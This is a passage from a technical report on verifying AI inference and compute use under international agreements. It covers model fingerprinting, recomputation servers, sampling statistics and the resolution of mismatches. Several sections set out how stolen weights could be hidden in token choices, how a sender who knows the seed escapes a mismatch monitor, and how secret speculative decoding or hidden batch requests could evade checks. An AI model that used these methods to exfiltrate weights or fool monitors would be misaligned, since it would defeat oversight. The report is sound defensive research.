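For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC of 0.985 at under 1% false alarms, and four tokens gave perfect separation. Detecting the 8-bit KV cache took about 16 tokens.

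Fingerprints are much smaller when the prover and verifier use the same chips. To detect the 8-bit KV cache almost perfectly, the prover had to store an average of 0.375 bytes per token when both used H200s, compared with 30 bytes when an H200 checked work from an A100.

The activation test does not show that the approved model wrote the answer. A prover could have a forbidden model write it, then run the approved model over the finished text and save a perfect fingerprint. This takes extra computing, so a company trying to save money would have little reason to do it, but a state hiding a more capable model might. The token test would probably catch this, because the forbidden model would often choose different tokens from the approved one. An agreement that relies on fingerprints should therefore require both tests.

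### Information that fits inside the tolerance

If the verifier accepts more than one token at some positions, the prover or an intruder can use the choice to send a message. Where two tokens are acceptable, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much information could leak this way if an intruder controlled a company's server and hid stolen weights in ordinary answers. For each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept. A position with one acceptable token carries no information, one with two carries at most one bit, and one with four carries at most two. The sum over all positions limits the total leak, whatever encoding the intruder uses.

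In the paper's tests, rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another.

The limit is a fraction of the traffic, so a busy data centre can still leak a lot of data. If 2% of positions carry one bit each, a 600-token answer can hide 12 bits. Cankaya's hypothetical data centre, which handles 17 billion requests a day, could then leak about 200 billion bits a day. A thief who could collect every answer would have the trillion-parameter model, compressed sixteenfold, in two and a half days. Stealing a four-kilobyte algorithmic secret would take fewer than 3,000 answers.

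Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody can choose the seeds, that the records are complete and that no other hidden channels exist. When the prover runs the data centre, the parties must enforce these conditions with the seed rules, network taps and physical security described earlier.

#### Looking for a pattern across answers

A sender who uses these choices often will cause more mismatches than rounding does. A verifier can look for the excess, but honest mismatches are common. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 41–87% of honest answers, depending on the model. When they raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous, at least 98% of the simulated honest streams triggered a false alarm within 250 answers.

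Their own monitor adds up evidence by betting. It starts with a stake of 1 and, before each answer, bets that large mismatches will be more common than in honest runs. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 200. If the prover is honest, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. After allowing for errors in measuring how often large mismatches occur in honest runs, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

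The monitor caught every sender who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. But a dishonest prover would normally know its own seeds, so the relevant case is the harder one, where the sender knows the seed. Such a sender can use only the positions where two tokens are nearly tied, which is where honest mismatches also occur. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught this sender at 0.026 bits per token but rarely at 0.010. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the sender within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Over those 250 answers, the sender could have leaked about 2,000 bits, enough for several encryption keys.

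### Tolerance compared with exactness

#### A changed model or number format

Approximate tests are best at detecting changes to the model or its number format. Cankaya found that the number format caused the largest numerical differences, followed by the attention software and the hardware model. Batch size and the division of work between chips had smaller effects. A test with enough tolerance for these smaller effects can therefore still detect a compressed model.

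Detecting a slightly retrained model may be harder. A prover could add a forbidden skill to an approved model by changing its weights slightly. On ordinary questions, the retrained model's answers might differ from the approved model's by less than the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this case. An exact check of the internal numbers should reveal almost any change to the weights.

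#### Hidden extra work

If a prover secretly adds requests to a batch, this may change only the rounding in the declared answers. An exact test can sometimes detect that change if the kernels are not batch-invariant, but an approximate test cannot, because it allows for rounding differences. Verifiers who use an approximate test must therefore rely on other evidence, such as chip time and network traffic, to find hidden requests.

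#### Disputes

Verde settles disputes by finding the first operation whose results differ, which works only if honest machines match exactly.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of search to inexact results. It first sets a limit for each operation by measuring how much the results vary between chips when the operation is run honestly. In a dispute, the two sides find the first part of the computation whose results differ by more than the limit, and keep dividing that part until one operation remains. A referee can then calculate the largest error that rounding could cause in that operation. If this does not settle the dispute, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured limit.

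The tests covered four AI models on four types of NVIDIA GPU, using 32-bit numbers. For language models and similar networks, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times as strict as the calculated ones. No attack succeeded and no honest result failed under the measured limits, but up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded when only the calculated limits were used.

The stricter method needs a committee with an honest majority, which two rival powers may be unable to assemble. The calculated limits need no committee, but they were derived for chips that follow the standard rounding rules. NVIDIA's matrix units cut off extra digits instead of rounding this way, so Yao and colleagues would need to redo their calculations for those units.

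Even a reliably detected mismatch may have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public, and found that two of those with high scores were using an older conversation format. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

### Cases that the tests left out

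Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested speculative decoding, because the version of vLLM they used did not support it. vLLM now does, and *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of several forms of it there.

Karvonen and colleagues propose that the prover record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token added after all the drafts were accepted. The server would then run both the drafting model and the main model. Other forms of speculative decoding would need different records. Some accept any draft token to which the main model assigns a high enough probability, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that these forms could leave more room for hidden messages.

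A prover could also declare ordinary decoding, secretly run speculative decoding instead, and use the time saved for hidden work. Rinberg and colleagues say speculative decoding often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. In one form, the main model accepts a drafted token only if it would have chosen the same one, so the output would look normal in the token test.

The published tests of hidden messages and altered settings also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly with short chat answers, and did not cover training. Rinberg and colleagues add that an attacker might find prompts that produce many near-ties, which would increase how much information could leak.

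### When an approximate check is enough

An approximate check is enough when a violation would change the prover's answers much more than ordinary rounding differences do. For example, it could enforce a rule that a company must serve its declared model without heavy compression. The parties could also use approximate checks during the first months of an agreement, while they are still collecting spare chips and testing emulators.

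Results must match exactly if the agreement forbids small changes to approved weights, uses rounding to verify batch sizes, or must rule out even short hidden messages. Untrusted replay also needs exact results, as explained earlier.

The parties could run an approximate check on every record they open, and an exact check on a random subset and on any record that fails the approximate one. An exact match would clear an honest prover whose answer failed only because it happened to contain many near-ties. Exact checks require the prover to keep its batch logs, software versions and seeds from the start, even if the first checks are only approximate.

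## Testing the server, choosing samples and resolving mismatches

A mismatch is useful evidence only if the parties know how often the server itself makes mistakes. Cankaya therefore wants tests that identify typical false alarms and their causes before anyone relies on the system.

### Tests before the server enters service

The parties could build a small test cluster with the same chips, software and network taps as a monitored data centre, and use it to run workloads whose history both sides know.

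The workloads used to measure false alarms should be honest ones, and should include busy periods when the batch size keeps changing, very long prompts, interrupted answers and software updates. If 3,000 honest records pass without a failure, the parties can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would fail. A server that checks 3,200 records a day could still raise about three false alarms a day. To show with the same confidence that it would raise fewer than one a year, the parties would need about 3.5 million honest records to pass in a row, which would take three years at that pace.

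The parties therefore can't rely on counting alone and have to find the cause of each false alarm. They should also record which ones disappear when the server repeats the run, since those do much less harm.

Planting false declarations measures how well the server detects them. A separate team should mix them with honest records so that the server's operators cannot give them special attention.

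| Planted falsehood | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| One changed bit in the stored traffic | Comparison of hashes |
| A compressed model declared as the original | Comparison of results |
| Four hidden requests added to a declared batch of 16 | Exact comparison, if the kernels are not batch-invariant |
| A seed that breaks the agreed rule | Recalculation of the seed |
| Records from two training runs joined together | Tests on every training segment |
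| An approved model helping with a forbidden task | Screening of the question and answer |

If the server catches all 300 planted examples of one kind, the parties can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of that kind. The result does not measure how well the server catches tricks the testers did not think of, so the parties should also pay outside attackers, known as a red team, to invent new ones.

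The prover also needs to test whether the server leaks secrets, because a server that catches every false claim might still leak them. The prover could load a worthless model containing a secret number and have the red team try to extract that number through the verdicts, their timing, radio signals or the power cable.

#### Inspecting parts at random

Besides the constant watch on the room, Cankaya would have inspectors occasionally check a random selection of optical splitters, one-way links, sensors and seals.

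A modest inspection schedule can catch a tampered part if the part has to stay in place. Suppose a room contains 40 optical parts and one is a fake. If inspectors take 10 at random to a laboratory each month and replace them with genuine ones, they have a 25% chance of finding the fake in the first month and a 97% chance within a year. The visits must be unannounced, or an attacker could put the genuine part back before the inspectors arrive.

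#### Retesting after updates

The parties should keep a fixed set of test workloads with hashes of the correct results, and re-run the set whenever either side changes its software. In Cankaya's inference tests, one change of CUDA version altered the results and another did not. NVIDIA's release notes listed relevant changes only for the first. Release notes can help testers decide where to look first, but they may omit a change that affects rounding.

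A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that developers would have to revalidate their software forever. For inference, most of this work is automatic. Re-running 3,000 test records takes less than a day on a server built to check 3,200 a day, though someone still has to investigate any whose results change.

### What exists in 2026

The parts of a recomputation system are at very different stages.

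| Part | State in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-runs of inference | Cankaya demonstrated them with ordinary software on NVIDIA chips | Tests on records from a busy commercial service |
| Emulator of NVIDIA chips | Working prototype, tested on a 4-billion-parameter model | Support for mixture-of-experts models, and more speed |
| Proof of memory erasure | First experiments by Amodo Design | A practical way to wipe large disks |
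| Network tap that both sides can accept | Published design | Engineering tests and attacks by a red team |
| Device that removes hidden signals from network traffic | Prototype on a programmable switch, built at Rice University | A version in fixed circuits, with no software to attack |
| Sealed room with rival clusters | Design | A complete prototype |

Ordinary network taps are a mature product. Cankaya gives the example of Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store trading traffic. But the parties to an agreement, unlike a stock exchange, have to assume that the maker of their taps may be working for a hostile state.

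Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the Verification SitRep, Amodo Design's status report on the field, finds significant progress on algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. The SitRep grades the security of recomputation servers as not on track, along with verification reporting, physical security and audits, and ways to confirm that taps are correctly installed. Red-team testing of recomputation has not started.

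Lucid Computing plans to improve on this within 18 months. It is setting up a testbed at a government-funded European research institute that already runs computing clusters for domestic users. The first version will add monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each and test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded.

Lucid Computing will build the system and repair its flaws, while the institute decides how to attack it. The company will not see the attack plan beforehand. The two will agree before testing begins on rules for publishing the results, including failures. The red team will try to replace firmware, forge attestation reports, falsify power readings, send hidden signals through the network and tamper with the hardware.

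The targets include estimating the amount of computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, detecting when someone moves the GPUs without permission, and detecting network traffic above approved limits. Lucid Computing must also fix every flaw that the testers rate as high or critical.

These targets do not include re-running a workload. The first design also keeps measurements of the network traffic but not the traffic itself, so it would not save the records that a recomputation server has to open. Lucid Computing plans to build recomputation prototypes for the red team to attack, but has not announced acceptance targets for them. It acknowledges that 16 GPUs are far smaller than a frontier cluster and that the system will not be ready for a treaty. Its plan to have separate teams build and attack the system is still a good model for testing a recomputation server.

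### How many records to check

Let *p* be the share of records that are false. A record drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier draws *n* records independently, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 0.1% are false, reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 checks. In general, 95% detection requires about 3 ÷ *p* checks and 99% detection about 4.6 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the share of records that are false.

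Cankaya calculates the following values:

| Records checked | Chance of finding a 1% false share | Chance of finding a 0.1% false share | Smallest false share found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.99% | 0.03% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a larger data centre doesn't need a larger sample to detect the same percentage. But in a larger data centre, that percentage amounts to more hidden work. In Cankaya's example of 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% is 17 million requests, or the work of about 200 GPUs if the requests are similar in size. The parties have to decide whether that much hidden computing would matter.

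Continuing the checks over more days makes small violations more likely to be detected. With 3,000 checks a day, a false share of 0.01% has a 26% chance of being detected on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days.

#### Keeping the choice unpredictable

The formula assumes that the prover cannot guess which records the verifier will draw. The prover must therefore commit to every record before the draw.

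The prover may also worry that the verifier will pick records to learn about a particular customer or military project. To prevent this, each side could choose a secret random number and send the other a hash of it. Once both hashes arrive, they reveal the numbers and combine them to select the records, so neither side can control the selection. If the prover refuses to reveal its number, it should fail the whole round, since it might otherwise cancel any draw that included a false record.

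The verifier will sometimes want a particular record, for example after a whistleblower's tip. The agreement could allow a small number of such requests, but the verifier should leave them out of the sampling statistics.

Records also differ in size. If every record is equally likely to be selected, a cheat can hide a lot of computing in a few very large records. Selecting each record with probability proportional to the computing it represents would solve this, because *p* would then measure the share of computing instead of the share of records.

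The labels in the prover's manifest would let the verifier sample categories of traffic, such as answers to requests and file downloads, separately. The server would check each record's label when it opened the record, so mislabelling would create another false record that the server could detect.

#### What the server fails to recognise

The formula also assumes that the server detects every false record it checks. If it detects only half of them and 0.1% of records are false, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%, and the verifier needs 6,000 checks to get back to 95%. More checks will not help with a kind of violation that the server never detects. The parties therefore need to test the server with planted false declarations before relying on the formula.

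#### Why one rare violation escapes

Suppose the prover breaks the rules with a single answer among 17 billion. If the verifier makes 3,000 checks, the chance that it checks that answer is about 1 in 5.7 million. If the prover does this once a day for a year, the chance of detection is still only about 1 in 15,500.

Sampling works for detecting large training runs and widespread use of a forbidden model, because both generate many records. It cannot reliably catch a single dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. To find that, the verifier needs other evidence, such as a whistleblower's tip about which record to open.

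#### Drawing whole batches

Cankaya reaches 3,200 checks by drawing 50 batches of 64 requests each, and treats the requests as 3,200 independent samples. Drawing whole batches is convenient because the server can re-run each one as it originally ran, but the statistics are valid only if false records are scattered among the batches.

A cheat could put all its false records in a few batches. If 0.1% of batches are entirely false, drawing 50 batches has only a 5% chance of including a false one, while drawing 3,200 requests individually has a 96% chance of including a false request. The verifier should therefore draw individual requests, even though the server then has to recreate more batches.

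### How large the server has to be

A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens, the total is:

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Averaged over a day, this is about 44 trillion operations per second. Cankaya took the sequence length from late-2025 data published by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. The average request there had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer. The re-run would take about 1/100,000 of the computing needed to run all of OpenRouter's daily traffic on a model of this size.

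#### Re-running on AI chips

One H100 working at 40% of its maximum speed could do the arithmetic in less than three hours, but its 80 gigabytes of memory could not hold a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. The weights alone require 13 H100s, so memory determines the server's minimum size.

Generating the answers one token at a time can also take longer than the arithmetic suggests. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds. If the 3,200 requests come from different batches and the kernels are not batch-invariant, the server has to recreate 3,200 batches, with filler in place of the other requests. Running these batches in sequence takes nearly 11 hours, which still fits within a day. With batch-invariant kernels, the server could combine requests from different batches and finish much sooner.

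#### Re-running on ordinary processors

Emulating the chip's rounding multiplies the work by at least ten, to about 440 trillion operations per second. This is the basis for Cankaya's estimate of at least 30 server processors.

The parties should allow for more capacity. If the server has to leave half of each day free for a second run, it must work twice as fast, which takes about 60 processors. Each cluster in the sealed room also needs its own processors. Emulating only 300 of the 3,200 records, as suggested earlier, would reduce the requirement to about six processors per cluster.

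Longer requests take more work to check without strengthening the statistical evidence. At 100,000 tokens per sequence, 3,200 checks take about 17 times as many operations. This figure is too low for models with ordinary attention, because Cankaya's formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. In a model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers, that work would equal the work of the feed-forward blocks once a sequence reaches roughly 24,000 tokens.

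### What to do about a mismatch

Cankaya says the parties need an agreed procedure for deciding whether each mismatch came from technical error or malice, but does not specify the details. Baker and colleagues list red-team tests and pilot programmes among the work still to do, and a pilot would be a good way to test such a procedure.

The right response depends on what went wrong.

| Result | Possible innocent cause | First response |
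|---|---|---|
| The prover cannot supply the record | A failed disk | Ask for the backup copy |
| The record does not match its hash | A damaged file | Ask for the backup copy |
| The clusters agree with each other but not with the record | A chip error in the data centre or a mistake in the prover's log | Test other explanations for the recorded result |
| The clusters disagree with each other | A chip error or software bug in the server | Repeat the run on different chips |

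#### Missing and altered records

If the backup copy is also missing or damaged, the prover should fail the challenge. Any more lenient rule would be easy to exploit. If the agreement excused the loss of 1 record in 1,000, a prover whose records were 0.1% false could claim to have lost each false record that the verifier drew.

Honest provers sometimes lose data, so the agreement could let them report losses before each draw, when they don't yet know which records the verifier will choose. The parties would still need to set a low limit on these reports and should count every lost record as potentially false.

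The prover could also blame the network tap for recording the wrong hash. But in Cankaya's design, the prover recalculates each hash on arrival, so it would notice a faulty tap at once. The agreement can therefore set a short deadline for such complaints and disallow any made after a challenge.

#### Errors inside the server

When the clusters disagree, the cause is probably an equipment error in the server room. A random error will usually disappear on a second run, but a damaged circuit may produce the same error every time. The second run should therefore use different chips of the same hardware model.

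If one cluster keeps giving a different result from the other two, inspectors should examine that cluster before asking the prover for more information. Otherwise the verifier could rig its cluster to fail and use the investigation to learn secrets. If all three clusters give different results, the parties should run a test workload with a known answer, because the checking software or the description of the workload may be at fault.

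#### Errors in the original computation

The hardest case is an honest record that the clusters cannot reproduce because one of the prover's own chips made an error. Repeating the run in the server only confirms the mismatch.

If the chip has a permanent defect, the parties can repeat the workload on it and see whether the same error returns. The prover should therefore record which chips handled each request and set aside any suspect chips. A random bit flip leaves no lasting defect to test for, but it should be very rare. At the higher of the rates that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, one silent error per 10,000 hours of GPU use, 200,000 GPUs would have 480 errors a day. Even if each error spoiled a whole batch of 64 answers, parties who checked 3,200 of 17 billion daily requests would encounter only about two spoiled answers a year.

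A flipped bit in a model's stored weights is an important exception, because it could affect every answer until the operator reloads the model. Regularly comparing the hash of the loaded weights with the approved hash would limit the damage and show when it began.

#### Mistakes in the prover's log

The prover may have run the declared model but recorded the wrong software version or batch size. The server can try a short list of alternatives, such as the version installed before the latest update. If one reproduces the result exactly, the parties know what the prover ran.

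Not every such mistake is harmless. If the prover declared a batch of 16 but only a batch of 20 reproduces the result, the prover may have hidden four requests and should have to produce their records.

#### Revealing more in stages

If these tests do not explain the mismatch, the verifier needs more information, but it should receive no more than each step requires:

1. The server opens another 300 records from the same chips and the same day. If 1% of them are false, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The verifier learns only how many fail.
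2. The verifier receives the hashes of the failed records and the type of failure.
3. The prover has a fixed time to explain the failure and supply evidence, such as maintenance logs. Inspectors from both sides test the original chips.
4. A few experts whom both sides have approved examine the record inside the sealed room. They can narrow the dispute to a single operation if the necessary intermediate results are available. Only an agreed finding leaves the room.

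The procedure stops as soon as the parties find a technical cause they can confirm. At the final deadline, the experts must classify the mismatch as a chip error, a mistake in the log, a violation or unexplained. Without a deadline, the prover could prolong the investigation until the result no longer mattered.

The verifier should not be able to start resolving a mismatch whenever it likes, because every stage reveals information. Before it starts, at least one cluster that the verifier does not own should also fail to reproduce the record. The information revealed should count towards the agreed limit on leakage from faults.

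### How unresolved errors protect a cheat

If honest workloads often cause mismatches that nobody can explain, the verifier has to tolerate some of them. Suppose 0.1% of honest records produce an unexplained mismatch. An honest prover would then average three in 3,000 checks. To keep the chance of a false accusation below 1%, the verifier would have to see at least nine before accusing the prover.

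If another 0.1% of a prover's records are false, 3,000 checks find six failures on average, and nine or more only 15% of the time. If honest records never failed, the same checks would catch the prover 95% of the time.

If unexplained honest failures fell to 1 in 100,000, the verifier could act after two failures. An honest prover would fail at least twice in about 1 of every 2,000 rounds, while the cheat would do so in 81% of them. Investigating the causes of errors can therefore improve detection more than adding checks.

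The reader who objected to endless revalidation also warned that a cheat could stay within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. The warning concerned AI models that screen records for forbidden uses, which are likely to raise false alarms much more often than exact re-runs. If such a model wrongly flags 1% of honest records, checking 3,000 of them produces about 30 false alarms. The parties should therefore count alarms from these models separately from failed re-runs, and have a person or a second model review each alarm before treating it as a possible violation.

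An unexplained failure should have consequences even if it doesn't justify an accusation. One option is to triple the number of checks at that data centre for the following month. An honest prover would have to supply more records. For a prover with a 0.03% false share, increasing each round from 3,000 checks to 9,000 would raise the chance of detection from 59% to 93%.
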